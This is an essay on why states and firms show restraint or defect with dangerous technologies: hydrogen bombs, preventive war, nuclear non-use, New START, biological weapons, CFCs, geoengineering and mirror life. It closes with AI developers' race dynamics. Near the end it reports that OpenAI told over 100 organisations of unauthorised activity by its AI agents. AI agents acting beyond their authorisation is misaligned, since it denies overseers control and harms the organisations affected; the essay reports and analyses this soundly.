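In October the General Advisory Committee of the Atomic Energy Commission, chaired by Oppenheimer, advised against a crash programme. All eight members present agreed. Six of them thought the United States should never build the weapon, because it would be suited mainly to killing huge numbers of civilians. Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi proposed asking other countries to join in a pledge not to develop it. They thought existing methods could detect a test, so a country that broke the pledge would probably be caught.

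The committee's majority also answered the argument that the Soviet Union would build the hydrogen bomb anyway. They said that an American programme would not deter a Soviet one, and that the United States could retaliate about as effectively with its large stock of atomic bombs if the Soviets ever used a hydrogen bomb. If so, the United States could wait without having to trust the Soviet Union.

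President Truman decided to go ahead with the hydrogen bomb on 31 January 1950, in a meeting that lasted about seven minutes. According to an official who worked on the decision, Truman asked whether the Russians could build one. When told that they could, he said the United States had no choice. By this account, he treated the Russians' ability to build the bomb as enough reason to assume they would.

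Later evidence gives each side some support. Andrei Sakharov, who worked on the Soviet hydrogen bomb, wrote in his memoirs that Stalin would have seen American restraint as a trick or as stupidity. If so, a pledge would have failed. But Herbert York, the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, argued in *The Advisors* (1976) that the United States could have waited safely, because its atomic bombs would have protected it while it caught up with any Soviet hydrogen bomb. The United States tested a full hydrogen device in 1952, and the Soviet Union tested a comparable design in 1955. Sakharov and York can both be right, since restraint might have failed to stop the Soviet programme without putting the United States in serious danger.

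### Testing and fallout

Atmospheric testing was closer to a tragedy of the commons. Each government learned from its own tests, while the fallout spread across borders. Castle Bravo contaminated inhabited islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to test only underground.

Complying with the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty was fairly easy for the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain, because they could still develop weapons by testing underground and each could detect most violations from a distance. France continued testing in the atmosphere until 1974, and China until 1980. Both were still developing their arsenals, so they had more to lose by stopping.

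### Why the United States did not use its monopoly

From 1945 to 1949 the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons, and its leaders knew that this would not last, so the motive for preventive war should have been strong. Bertrand Russell and Winston Churchill both argued at times for using or threatening to use the American bomb before Stalin had his own. Quester's *Nuclear Monopoly* (2000) sets out the case for fighting a preventive war with primitive atomic bombs to avoid a later one in which both sides had hydrogen bombs. Blackwell writes in a review of the book, *A-Bomb Monopoly and Centenary*, that Quester examines every hypothesis about why no such war happened.

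Historians disagree about how seriously Americans considered such a war. *Historical Trends on Preemption* finds no serious contemplation of it and gives a strong moral aversion to starting wars as probably the most important reason. The military historian Gentile writes that the idea became widespread after 1945, but that leaders were often cryptic about it because it conflicted with the ideal of never striking first. If he is right, a lack of open discussion is weak evidence that nobody was interested.

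Marc Trachtenberg's article *A "Wasting Asset"* (1988–89) supports Gentile, finding that many officials and military officers took preventive war seriously well into the 1950s. Groves wrote soon after the war that if the United States were ruthlessly realistic, it would destroy any unfriendly country's ability to make atomic weapons. In August 1950 the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, publicly called for a war to compel cooperation for peace. The State Department disowned the speech, and the next month the air force suspended the head of its Air War College for similar remarks. In 1953 President Eisenhower wondered in a memorandum whether duty to future generations might require starting a war at the best moment. His administration formally rejected preventive war the next year.

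The military case for attacking the Soviet Union was weaker than one might expect from the American nuclear monopoly. The United States had about a dozen bombs in 1947 and roughly fifty in 1948. In May 1949 a committee working for the Joint Chiefs of Staff reported that an atomic attack on seventy Soviet cities would not defeat the Soviet Union. The Soviet army could also have overrun much of Western Europe in response, so an attack would have risked heavy losses even though the Soviet Union had no bomb.

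NSC-68, a secret review of American strategy, made much the same points in April 1950 and added that a surprise attack would be repugnant to many Americans. According to the biography *America's Cold Warrior*, Paul Nitze, who led the drafting, thought war had become considerably more likely since the Soviet test. He still recommended a military build-up rather than an attack.

The early 1950s are therefore a better test of moral or political restraint than the monopoly years. By 1953 the United States had more than a thousand bombs, while the Soviet Union had few and could barely deliver them to American cities. A first strike was more feasible than it had been in 1948, and the opportunity was clearly disappearing, but the United States still did not attack. Eisenhower's objections were partly practical. In 1954 he asked his officers what anyone would do with a ruined territory stretching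 from the Elbe to Vladivostok.

Preventive war also makes sense only if a later war is likely. The diplomat George Kennan argued that Soviet leaders were more patient than Hitler and that the United States could contain them until their system decayed. An article from the Carnegie Council, an American ethics institute, argues more generally that governments can almost never be certain enough that a war is coming to justify attacking first. A preventive attack on the Soviet Union would have killed millions of people, and the war it was meant to prevent never happened.

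Governments have been more willing to attack a rival out of fear of its future strength when it did not yet have a bomb and they expected little retaliation. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian one in 2007, and Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in 2025.

### How often fear has started a war

In *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth* (1995), the political scientist Dan Reiter looked for preemptive wars among the 67 wars between states from 1816 to 1980. He counted a war as preemptive if the attacker started it mainly because it expected to be attacked soon. He found only three: the First World War, China's entry into the Korean War in 1950, and Israel's attack on Egypt in 1967. He thought other motives mattered even in those cases. Reiter argued that the political costs of striking first usually deter leaders who see a military advantage in it.

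Under 5 per cent of major wars since Napoleon count as preemptive, but the share rises to between 19 and 33 per cent if preventive wars are included, depending on how researchers classify them. *Historical Trends on Preemption* points out that the two motives are hard to tell apart in a leader who thinks war is inevitable in the long run.

We also can't tell from Reiter's count how likely a frightened state is to attack, because we would need to know how many times leaders believed an attack was imminent. The three wars could have come from ten such crises, which would mean that fear is very dangerous, or from two hundred, which would mean that leaders nearly always find another way. Preemptive wars were rare, but one of the three was the First World War, so they account for more of the harm than their number suggests.

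Nuclear crises are even harder to count, because people disagree about which ones were dangerous. In November 1983, NATO staff rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer 83. Soviet intelligence had been looking for signs of a surprise attack since 1981, and six weeks before the exercise a Soviet satellite system had mistakenly reported the launch of five American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack would involve far more missiles. During the exercise, Soviet commanders placed some nuclear-capable aircraft in East Germany and Poland on heightened alert. Leonard Perroots, a senior American intelligence officer in Europe, noticed unusual activity but advised against raising the American alert in response.

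An American intelligence estimate in 1984 concluded that Soviet leaders had seen no real danger of imminent war. In 1990 a presidential advisory board concluded instead that the United States might have unknowingly put relations with the Soviet Union on a hair trigger, and that officers such as Perroots had acted correctly, but on instinct rather than instructions. In *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), the historian Simon Miles used Eastern bloc archives to argue that Warsaw Pact officials understood that NATO was holding an exercise and did not expect an attack.

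There is good evidence that Soviet forces took precautions, but much less that anyone in Moscow came close to ordering a strike. The Cato Institute's *How Dangerous?* goes further, arguing that there has been no real threat of thermonuclear war since the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Miles's findings fit that claim, though Perroots could not have known them at the time. If he had raised the alert, Soviet commanders would have had better reason to fear an attack.

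### Retaliation, taboo, caution or luck

Secure retaliation is the explanation for non-use closest to the theory. It fits the absence of a superpower war since the mid-1960s, by which time either side could expect to be destroyed in return if it attacked. It cannot explain the absence of such a war before then, or why nuclear powers have lost wars to countries without nuclear weapons rather than use their own, as the United States did in Vietnam and the Soviet Union did in Afghanistan.

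The political scientist Nina Tannenwald argues that a moral taboo explains much of this restraint. Her best evidence is that officials who wanted to use nuclear weapons complained about the taboo. In 1953 the American secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, wanted to break down what he saw as a false distinction between nuclear and other weapons. *Containing the Atom* argues that Nitze and other officials deliberately established a tradition of non-use between 1945 and 1950.

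But the same cases also have military explanations. A group of scientists advising the Pentagon concluded in 1967 that nuclear weapons would give the United States no decisive advantage in Vietnam, because the enemy offered few suitable targets and might obtain such weapons from its allies. A taboo would be easier to identify in cases where a leader turned down a nuclear attack that clearly promised victory at little risk, but there are few such cases, if any.

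Surveys suggest that the public's moral objection to using nuclear weapons is weaker than a taboo. In 2015, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino asked Americans about an imagined war with Iran in which a nuclear attack on a city would save 20,000 American soldiers. Close to 60 per cent said they would approve of the attack, even when it would kill 2 million civilians. Leaders facing the real decision may feel differently, and historical evidence suggests that many have.

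The Cuban missile crisis shows how much could depend on individual leaders, since others with the same weapons might have decided differently. Kennedy's military advisers recommended an air attack on Cuba, but he chose a blockade. Fidel Castro urged Khrushchev to launch a nuclear strike if the Americans invaded, but Khrushchev refused.

Luck may have mattered in the same crisis. American ships dropped small explosive charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface, unaware that it carried a nuclear torpedo. In some accounts, the captain wanted to prepare the torpedo for firing and a senior officer, Vasili Arkhipov, talked him out of it. In others, the captain seems less serious about using it. Arkhipov was aboard because he was the flotilla's chief of staff, not as a planned safeguard.

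These explanations overlap. A secure arsenal gives a cautious leader time to wait, and a taboo makes other leaders less likely to consider striking. *Rethinking the Bomb* (2019) argues that neither the leading theories nor the leading histories fully explain important American choices about nuclear weapons. *Nuclear Weapons and American Grand Strategy* (Gavin, 2019) argues that part of the problem is that historians deal in context and uncertainty while policymakers want general lessons, and that the central event, a nuclear exchange, never happened. Secure retaliation is the best-supported explanation for peace between well-armed rivals, but nobody has found a convincing way to measure how much each factor contributed to the rest of the record.

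### Why survival is weak evidence of safety

Eighty-one years without a nuclear war would be quite likely even if the risk were high, so the record does not show that the danger is very low. If the chance of nuclear war were 1 per cent a year, the chance of avoiding one for 81 years would be 44 per cent. At 2 per cent a year it would be 19 per cent, and at 3 per cent it would be 8 per cent. The record makes a constant risk of 5 or 10 per cent a year hard to believe, but it is too short to distinguish a risk of 1 per cent from one of 0.1 per cent.

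A further problem is that everyone who studies the record is a survivor. Suppose there were many worlds like ours, some with a 0.1 per cent yearly risk of nuclear war and others with a 3 per cent risk. After 81 years, 92 per cent of the safer worlds and 8 per cent of the more dangerous ones would have avoided war. A peaceful history would therefore seem to favour, by about 11 to 1, the view that our world is one of the safer ones.

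If a nuclear war left only a tenth as many historians, 99 per cent of surviving historians in the safer worlds would look back on a peaceful past. In the dangerous worlds, about 48 per cent would, because the worlds that had suffered a war would have so few historians. On this way of counting, a peaceful record is evidence of only about 2 to 1 for the safer kind of world. If nuclear war left no historians at all, every historian would find a peaceful record, however dangerous the world had been.

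Philosophers disagree about this correction. Some hold that a person's own existence is evidence for worlds with more survivors, and on that view the ratio goes back to 11 to 1. The simpler point about small numbers doesn't depend on who is right.

Near misses provide some evidence about the risk of nuclear war, since they leave records in worlds that survive. But a false alarm that an officer correctly dismissed can be read as evidence that the system works or that it nearly failed. The number of steps that remained between the alarm and a launch is more informative than the alarm itself, but governments keep much of that information secret.

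The nuclear record is also a poor guide to other technologies because it depended partly on luck. Bostrom thinks that luck, rather than careful policy, has so far kept humanity from inventing anything that destroys its inventors. Nuclear weapons happened to need rare materials and large factories, and submarines were hard to find. With a technology that lacked those features, the same kinds of leader could produce a very different record.

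### Whether secure retaliation will last

In *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017), Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued that better accuracy and sensing are making nuclear forces easier to destroy. They calculated that an American land-based missile had a 54 per cent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and a 74 per cent chance by 2017. For submarine-launched missiles, the chance had risen from 9 to 80 per cent. They also expected satellites, drones and faster computing to make mobile missiles and submarines harder to hide.

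High accuracy threatens a small arsenal much more than a large one. Suppose an attacker aims two warheads at each silo and each warhead has an 80 per cent chance of destroying it. If the failures are independent, each silo has a 4 per cent chance of surviving. Against 20 silos, the attacker has a 44 per cent chance of destroying them all. Against 100, the chance is under 2 per cent, and an average of four missiles would survive. An attacker would still have to deal with submarines and mobile launchers.

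This helps explain China's build-up. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, a chapter of the SIPRI Yearbook, estimate that China had about 620 warheads in January 2026, up from around 600 a year earlier. They cite an American assessment that China has loaded more than 100 missiles into three new silo fields. China may also have begun to keep a few warheads, perhaps up to 34, on missiles in peacetime. Together with the early-warning system it is still developing, this would appear to strengthen its ability to retaliate.

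Early warning also lets a state that fears for its missiles plan to launch them as soon as it detects an attack. This makes a disarming strike less attractive but a false alarm more dangerous. Kristensen and Korda estimate that 2,100 to 2,200 warheads, almost all of them Russian or American, are on high alert.

Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani argued in *The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?* (2025) that overcoming nuclear deterrence would be hard even with very capable AI. An attacker would have to find and destroy nearly all of the defender's nuclear forces at once, with no chance to rehearse, and the defender could respond with decoys, more launchers and better-protected communications. Fearon's argument about countermeasures, which Rendall and colleagues reported in 2026, supports the same conclusion.

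This answers fears about the Russian and American arsenals better than fears about smaller ones such as North Korea's. It also assumes that defenders notice new detection methods in time, but a country that learned to track submarines would have strong reason to keep it secret. Secure retaliation also depends on what leaders believe. Even during the Cold War, American and Soviet officials never fully accepted that their vulnerability was permanent, and both countries kept looking for ways to escape it.

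### After New START

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, expired on 5 February 2026. According to the Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026), the treaty had limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 missiles and bombers. Vladimir Putin had offered to keep to the limits for another year if the United States did the same. Donald Trump wanted a new treaty that included China, which refused.

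Inspections under the treaty had already stopped in 2020, during the pandemic, and never resumed. Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026) reports that Russia also halted the required data exchanges in 2023. Thomas DiNanno, an American under-secretary of state, argued that extending the treaty would not have benefited the United States, because it did not include China or limit Russia's shorter-range weapons.

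It is unclear whether any informal limit replaced New START. Lewis and Stein (2026, *(Just Like) New START is Over*) mention a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. But when asked whether the United States and Russia had agreed to keep to the old terms, the White House spokeswoman answered "Not to my knowledge" (Tandon, 2026, *Trump urges new nuclear treaty after Russia agreement ends*). Russia said that it no longer considered itself bound, although the Russian newspaper Kommersant reported that Moscow had declared that it intended to keep observing the limits (*Гатилов*, 2026). By August, Washington had declined to discuss the Russian offer, according to Kommersant (*Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, 2026).

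The United States and Russia could both quickly deploy more nuclear warheads by moving them from storage onto existing missiles. Russia's envoy in Geneva claimed in Sputnik's *New START Treaty Not Extended* (2026) that Washington had said it was ready to do so, but Sputnik is a Russian state outlet and the envoy had an interest in blaming the United States.

Adding warheads to missiles in silos could make a crisis less stable. If an attacker needs two warheads to destroy a silo, it must use two to eliminate a missile that carries only one. If the missile carries three, the same two warheads destroy three, which makes striking first more attractive. Warheads on submarines at sea do not create this problem as long as the submarines stay hidden.

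The loss of information may matter as much as the loss of limits. Kristensen and Korda used to draw on official treaty data but now have to rely on estimates. Governments have their own satellites and spies, but they also know less than they did when inspectors could look inside a missile and count the warheads. With less reliable information, each side is more likely to plan for the worst.

On 19 November 2026, Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and repeated Reagan and Gorbachev's 1985 statement that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". They promised to discuss reducing nuclear risks. Mint's *Trump, Xi and Putin revive Reagan-Gorbachev nuclear pledge* notes that they set no timetable and did not mention a three-way agreement to reduce their arsenals. The 1985 statement helped lead to treaties in 1987 and 1991, but those were between two countries with arsenals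 of similar size. China has about a seventh as many warheads as Russia, and an analyst quoted by Cole (2026), in *Winners and Losers From Trump, Xi and Putin’s Summit*, thinks China avoided committing to negotiations it considers unfair.

If China would rather have no limits than be held to its present numbers, the three countries are closer to deadlock than to a prisoner's dilemma, and better inspections would not produce a treaty. That could change if China mainly wants to be sure it can retaliate, because once it has enough protected missiles for that, it may have more to gain from limits on the other two.

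## Cases of restraint and defection: biological weapons, ozone, geoengineering and mirror life

Governments expected nuclear weapons to bring them great security and power, which made the weapons hard to give up. Other dangerous technologies have offered less, or carried penalties that nuclear weapons did not. Biological weapons, ozone-depleting chemicals, solar geoengineering and mirror life differ in five ways that matter in the theory: how many actors could use the technology, what a user would gain, whether others would notice cheating, whether a safer substitute exists, and what penalty a user would face.

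### Biological weapons

By the late 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union both had advanced biological weapons. Tucker and Mahan (2009), in *President Nixon's Decision to Renounce the U.S. Offensive Biological Weapons Program*, describe an American complex with a laboratory in Maryland, an open-air test site in Utah and a factory in Arkansas that loaded agents into bombs and spray tanks. On 25 November 1969 Nixon renounced these weapons without asking for anything in return, and limited further research to defence. Three months later he also renounced toxins, the poisons that living things produce.

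The United States was giving up a weapon it could do without. Nixon's speechwriter William Safire recalled him saying that the country would answer a germ attack with nuclear weapons. It also had an interest in discouraging other countries from acquiring such weapons. *Biological warfare*, a review in Issues in Science and Technology of Ed Regis's history of the American programme, calls it plausible that planners feared poorer countries would acquire germs as a "poor man's atomic bomb". Secret field trials had shown that biological weapons could kill on a huge scale, so on this account Nixon deliberately misled other governments by implying that they had little military value. Criticism of American herbicide use in Vietnam probably influenced him too, according to the review.

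If this is right, restraint was the dominant strategy for the United States. It preferred to go without biological weapons whatever the Soviet Union did, so it could give them up without waiting for a treaty or requiring inspections.

Britain had already proposed a ban in July 1969, but the Soviet Union opposed it until 1971. According to the Virtual Biosecurity Center's *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, the two superpowers negotiated the final text and dropped the British draft's ban on research and its system of on-site verification. The Biological Weapons Convention, signed in 1972 and in force from 1975, forbids states to develop, produce or stockpile the weapons. A member that suspects a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

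The Soviet Union joined the Convention and secretly expanded its programme. *Bioweapons from Russia*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, describes how the country violated the treaty for nearly two decades under the cover of the Academy of Sciences, two civilian ministries and a supposed pharmaceutical organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and American officials suspected the truth but could not prove it. The full scale of the programme became known only when senior scientists defected in 1989 and 1992.

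Some Soviet diplomats knew that their government was lying. The United States and Britain made a formal complaint in May 1990, and Biopreparat helped write the denial. According to a University of Maryland presentation (2013), Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat scientist, delivered the text to the deputy foreign minister, Victor Karpov, and Karpov said he knew none of it was true.

The Soviet leaders' aims for the programme are less clear. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, stresses the promise of new biotechnologies, especially recombinant DNA, which lets scientists combine genes from different organisms. Some Soviet biologists had their own reasons to promote these technologies, as the programme brought money to a field that had fallen badly behind under Stalin. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a vice-president of the Academy of Sciences, argued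 to the leadership that modern genetics had military value.

Another possible motive is fear of a hidden American programme. In the late 1960s the United States ran a deception campaign that falsely implied it had one. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, which summarizes a book by Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, reports that this may have reinforced a Soviet belief that the Americans had never stopped their weapons work. But Leitenberg, who interviewed former Politburo staff, diplomats and weapons scientists, later testified to the U.S. House of Representatives that the campaign had not affected the decision to violate the treaty (*The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, 2014).

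If Soviet leaders broke the treaty because they thought the Americans were already breaking it, the countries were in something like an assurance game, and inspections of American laboratories might have helped. If Soviet leaders wanted the weapons anyway, inspections could only have exposed the violation. Leitenberg's interviews favour the second explanation, though officials speaking years later may not have known or admitted all of their superiors' reasons.

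Inspections would have been difficult in either case, because vaccine and drug factories use much of the same equipment as weapons plants. The United States rejected a draft inspection agreement in 2001, arguing that it would miss cheats and expose commercial and defence secrets. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Russia Biological Overview* notes that Russia denies having biological weapons and that Western officials still doubt its compliance.

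### Ozone-depleting chemicals

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then used in refrigerators, foams and spray cans, would drift into the stratosphere and destroy ozone, which shields life from ultraviolet light. The harm was slow and cumulative. No country or company could have caused a disaster by itself in a single year, and governments had time to tighten a weak agreement. The problem was closer to Bostrom's Type-2b vulnerability than to Type-2a, and nobody stood to win a war or permanently dominate an industry by releasing CFCs first. The case is useful here because a treaty visibly changed what firms and states stood to gain.

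A few chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, made about a quarter. DuPont largely dropped its search for substitutes in the early 1980s. The likely replacements were more expensive, so a firm that switched alone would have lost customers to rivals still selling CFCs. A limit on every producer removed that problem and created a market in which companies with strong research departments could expect to do well. DuPont publicly supported international limits in 1986, and in 1988 it announced that it would stop making CFCs.

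Some governments also had good reason to cut CFCs for their own sake. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that, even if no other country followed, the cuts would bring the United States benefits worth many times their cost, mainly through fewer deaths from skin cancer. The danger was that production would move to countries outside the treaty.

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 dealt with this by banning trade in CFCs between members and non-members, and later restricted trade in some products that contained them. It came into force only when states responsible for two-thirds of world consumption had joined. After that, a country that stayed out lost access to most of the market, the kind of penalty Barrett recommends in his theory of treaties. Poorer countries got ten extra years to comply and, from 1990, a fund to help pay for the change. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992,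 after richer countries had agreed to the fund.

The original protocol only required members to halve their use of the main CFCs. Later amendments required a complete phase-out, and every member of the United Nations has ratified the treaty.

Cheating has still occurred, but a factory that makes CFCs cannot easily hide the gas that escapes. In 2018 atmospheric scientists found that emissions of CFC-11, one of the most important CFCs, had been rising since about 2012, although countries reported production close to zero. Measurements in South Korea and Japan traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese authorities acted against illegal producers, and by 2019 emissions had fallen sharply.

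### Solar geoengineering

Solar geoengineering would cool the planet by reflecting a little more sunlight into space, usually by spraying fine particles into the stratosphere. Volcanic eruptions can cool the planet in the same way. Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines released about 15 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide in 1991 and cooled the world by roughly half a degree over the following year or so. In a May 2025 summary, the UN Scientific Advisory Board said these methods could lower temperatures relatively quickly but warned of a wide range of unintended consequences.

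One state could carry out stratospheric geoengineering alone, and particles released in its airspace would spread around the world. This makes it the standard example of Weitzman's "free driver". Wake Smith and Gernot Wagner estimated in 2018 that a modest programme would cost about 2.25 billion dollars a year over its first 15 years, which dozens of governments could afford. They would need a new type of aircraft to carry heavy loads to about 20 kilometres, but the engineering is not especially difficult.

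A geoengineering programme large enough to change the climate would be hard to hide, since it would require thousands of flights and satellites would detect the particles. The particles also fall out of the stratosphere within a year or two, so whoever ran the programme would have to keep replacing them. This would give other states time to object, offer a deal or threaten sanctions before the cooling became large. Because the particles are so short-lived, it would also be dangerous to stop suddenly after masking a lot of warming for decades, as most of that warming would return within years.

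Private companies have so far moved faster than governments on geoengineering, though on a tiny scale. In 2022 the American start-up Make Sunsets released balloons carrying small amounts of sulphur dioxide in Mexico without asking permission, and it sells "cooling credits" to customers. Mexico announced a ban on such experiments in response in January 2023, and in 2025 the US Environmental Protection Agency demanded information about the company's activities. Stardust Solutions, an Israeli-American firm, raised 60 million dollars in 2025 to develop its own reflective particle. It hopes to sell the technology to governments and says it will not deploy it without them. Neither company can profit much from changing the climate without a buyer that has a large budget.

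Governments have mostly argued over geoengineering research. Harvard scientists planned a balloon test in Sweden in 2021 but called it off after objections from the Saami Council and environmental groups, and the university ended the project in 2024. In 2025, Britain's research agency ARIA announced about 57 million pounds for climate-cooling research, including small outdoor experiments. Tennessee and Florida have banned geoengineering. A Swiss proposal for a UN expert group failed in 2024 because countries could not agree on the group's purpose. Members of the Convention on Biological Diversity adopted the main international decision against geoengineering in 2010, but it is not binding.

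No government is known to have tried to cool the planet in this way. This is only weak evidence of restraint, because few governments seem to want the cooling enough to accept the diplomatic consequences, which the players in Abatayo and colleagues' experiment did not face. A country that suffered a series of lethal heatwaves might want it much more, and cutting emissions would work too slowly to be a short-term substitute.

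### Mirror life

Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like a pair of gloves. Known life builds its proteins from "left-handed" amino acids and its DNA from "right-handed" components. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite form of each. Evolution cannot produce one because it would have to reverse all these molecules at once, but scientists might eventually build one.

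In December 2024, 38 scientists urged in *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) that nobody create mirror bacteria. Immune systems recognise microbes largely by the shapes of their molecules, so they might fail to respond to a mirror bacterium. Viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect it, and many predators might be unable to digest it. It could feed on nutrients that have no handedness, which are common in nature and inside possible hosts. The scientists could not rule out lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans.

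Their evidence is indirect, because nobody can test how a whole mirror bacterium would behave without making one. Experiments have found, for example, that mirror proteins resist being cut up, a step that normally precedes an immune response, and do not reliably trigger antibodies. But most of the group had started out sceptical, and some had regarded building a mirror organism as a long-term goal, so they had more reason to dismiss the danger than to exaggerate it.

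As a safeguard, a laboratory could design a mirror bacterium to depend on an artificial nutrient, but mutation or human error might defeat that. Once the first one existed, someone else could also remove the dependence fairly easily.

The benefits of mirror bacteria appear small. Mirror molecules can make longer-lasting drugs, and mirror bacteria might produce these molecules, but chemists can already make many of them directly. The WHO reaches the same conclusion in *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) and sees little other benefit beyond scientific curiosity. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American research institute, contrasts mirror bacteria with nuclear weapons, which gave their owners a strategic advantage. It also reports that leading scientists in China, the United States and Europe agree that mirror bacteria should not be created.

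In "Castle Bravissimo", fear of a rival's monopoly on the bomb was a reason to test. A mirror bacterium that infected everyone, by contrast, would give its maker no advantage, so one country's project would be no reason for another to start its own. In a RAND study, *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) therefore advise the United States to commit to never developing mirror life, even if it suspects that others are doing so.

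Someone who misjudged the payoffs might still create mirror life. Kalra and colleagues list people who reject the warnings, people who think they can contain the organism, and people who think they could control it as a weapon. The Soviet programme shows that scientists can persuade a government to pursue a new biological weapon, and that a government may not believe a rival that announces restraint. Kalra and colleagues want the United States to avoid secrecy and any statement that might start a competition, and to work with China in particular.

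There is still time to agree on rules before anyone has a mirror organism to defend. Adamala and colleagues thought in 2024 that the ability to create one was at least a decade away and would take large investments. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Kalra, Nicotra and colleagues, 2026) gives a range of ten to thirty years. But work on synthetic cells is progressing. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* reports that in 2026 researchers at the University of Minnesota assembled a non-mirror synthetic cell that could copy its genome, grow and divide for a few generations.

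The commitments made by late 2026 are mostly recommendations:

- Participants at a 2025 biotechnology conference at Asilomar, California, signed a statement against creating mirror life unless research convincingly showed that it would not pose severe risks. UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee recommended a precautionary worldwide moratorium, as The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports.
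- The UN Scientific Advisory Board published a brief in March 2026. United Nations University summarizes it as a call for action by many countries, such as a global forum that would set clear "red lines".
- The U.S. government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), issued on 20 July, bars federal funding for the creation of mirror organisms.

The American policy is the only one of these with penalties. Researchers who fail to recognise and report prohibited work can lose their federal grants and become ineligible for life-sciences funding for up to five years. The policy does not yet ban privately funded work, which a government working group is to consider. Institutions that take no federal money are only "strongly encouraged" to apply similar controls. There is no binding global ban, and Britain's main research funder has, according to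 The Biologist, only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people might misuse.

Scientists also disagree about where a ban should begin. Adamala and colleagues would prevent anyone from making a complete mirror genome or a full set of mirror proteins. Some scientists would set the limit earlier, at a mirror version of the ribosome, the part of a cell that assembles proteins. An earlier limit would leave a wider margin of safety but interfere with more of the useful research.

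Detecting a violation would be hard. ScienceAlert's *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity* describes an untested proposal to identify mirror organisms by the way light spirals from a treated sample. Even if the method works, it would find the organism only after someone had made it. Kalra, Crawford and colleagues think containment might already be impossible by then, and they expect few reliable warning signs beforehand.

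### Which features go with restraint

| | Biological weapons | Ozone-depleting chemicals | Solar geoengineering | Mirror life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capable actors | Two superpowers, later many states | A few large producers, many users | Dozens of states | None yet |
| Gain to a user | Small for the United States, apparently large to Soviet leaders | Modest profits | Small now, perhaps large later | Very small, unless someone misjudges it |
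| Visibility of cheating | Poor | Good | Good at full scale | Poor |
| Substitute | Nuclear deterrence | Other chemicals | None that works quickly | Chemical synthesis |
| Penalty | Almost none | Loss of trade | Diplomatic, uncertain | Loss of American federal funding |
| Result so far | American restraint, Soviet defection | Near-complete phase-out | No large-scale use | No known attempt to finish one |

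Restraint is most closely associated with a low gain from going ahead, and a good substitute often keeps that gain low. But a substitute does not guarantee restraint. The Soviet Union had thousands of nuclear weapons and still wanted biological ones, and it faced little risk of exposure or punishment. Some firms and states stood to gain by continuing with CFCs, and trade penalties and the evidence in the atmosphere probably restrained them. Mirror life is as hard to monitor as biological weapons, so for now restraint depends on nearly everyone continuing to believe that they have nothing to gain from it.

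The number of actors capable of using a technology does not reliably predict whether they will show restraint. Only two superpowers had large biological arsenals in 1970, and one of them cheated on a vast scale. Dozens of states could probably pay for geoengineering, but none has used it. Still, more actors mean more chances that one of them will misjudge the benefit, so the number could matter more as the technologies become cheaper.

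These four cases were chosen because they are well known, so they cannot prove a rule. They differ in too many ways to show which feature mattered most, and the results for geoengineering and mirror life could change. Successful concealment also looks the same as restraint, so the same table made in 1975 would have listed the Soviet Union as having given up biological weapons. None of these technologies offered a realistic prospect of lasting dominance to whoever used it first, so restraint in these cases is a poor guide to how states or firms would treat a technology that did.

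## AI developers and governments: what they say and what they do

Some developers of advanced AI think it could give its first owner lasting dominance, and many of them also think it could cause a catastrophe. Critics dispute both claims. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will transform economies over decades, as electricity did, and that a catastrophe caused by AI with the wrong goals is a speculative risk. Rendall and colleagues, who take that risk seriously, suggest that the philosopher David Thorstad has made one of the strongest cases against the idea that AI could rapidly improve itself far beyond human ability.

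Known incidents have been serious but nowhere near devastating. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. This is evidence that developers do not fully control their systems, but not that losing control would devastate civilization.

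Developers who believe haste could end in disaster, but hurry anyway, are in the position the theory describes even if they are wrong about the risk, because a race depends on what the competitors believe. Whether advanced AI is in fact a Type-2a vulnerability depends on who is right about the danger.

### What developers say they want

In January 2026, an interviewer at the World Economic Forum in Davos asked Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. Fudenberg and Koh report that he answered "I think so". Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, said he would prefer this and that it would be better for the world, but that an enforceable agreement was very hard to reach.

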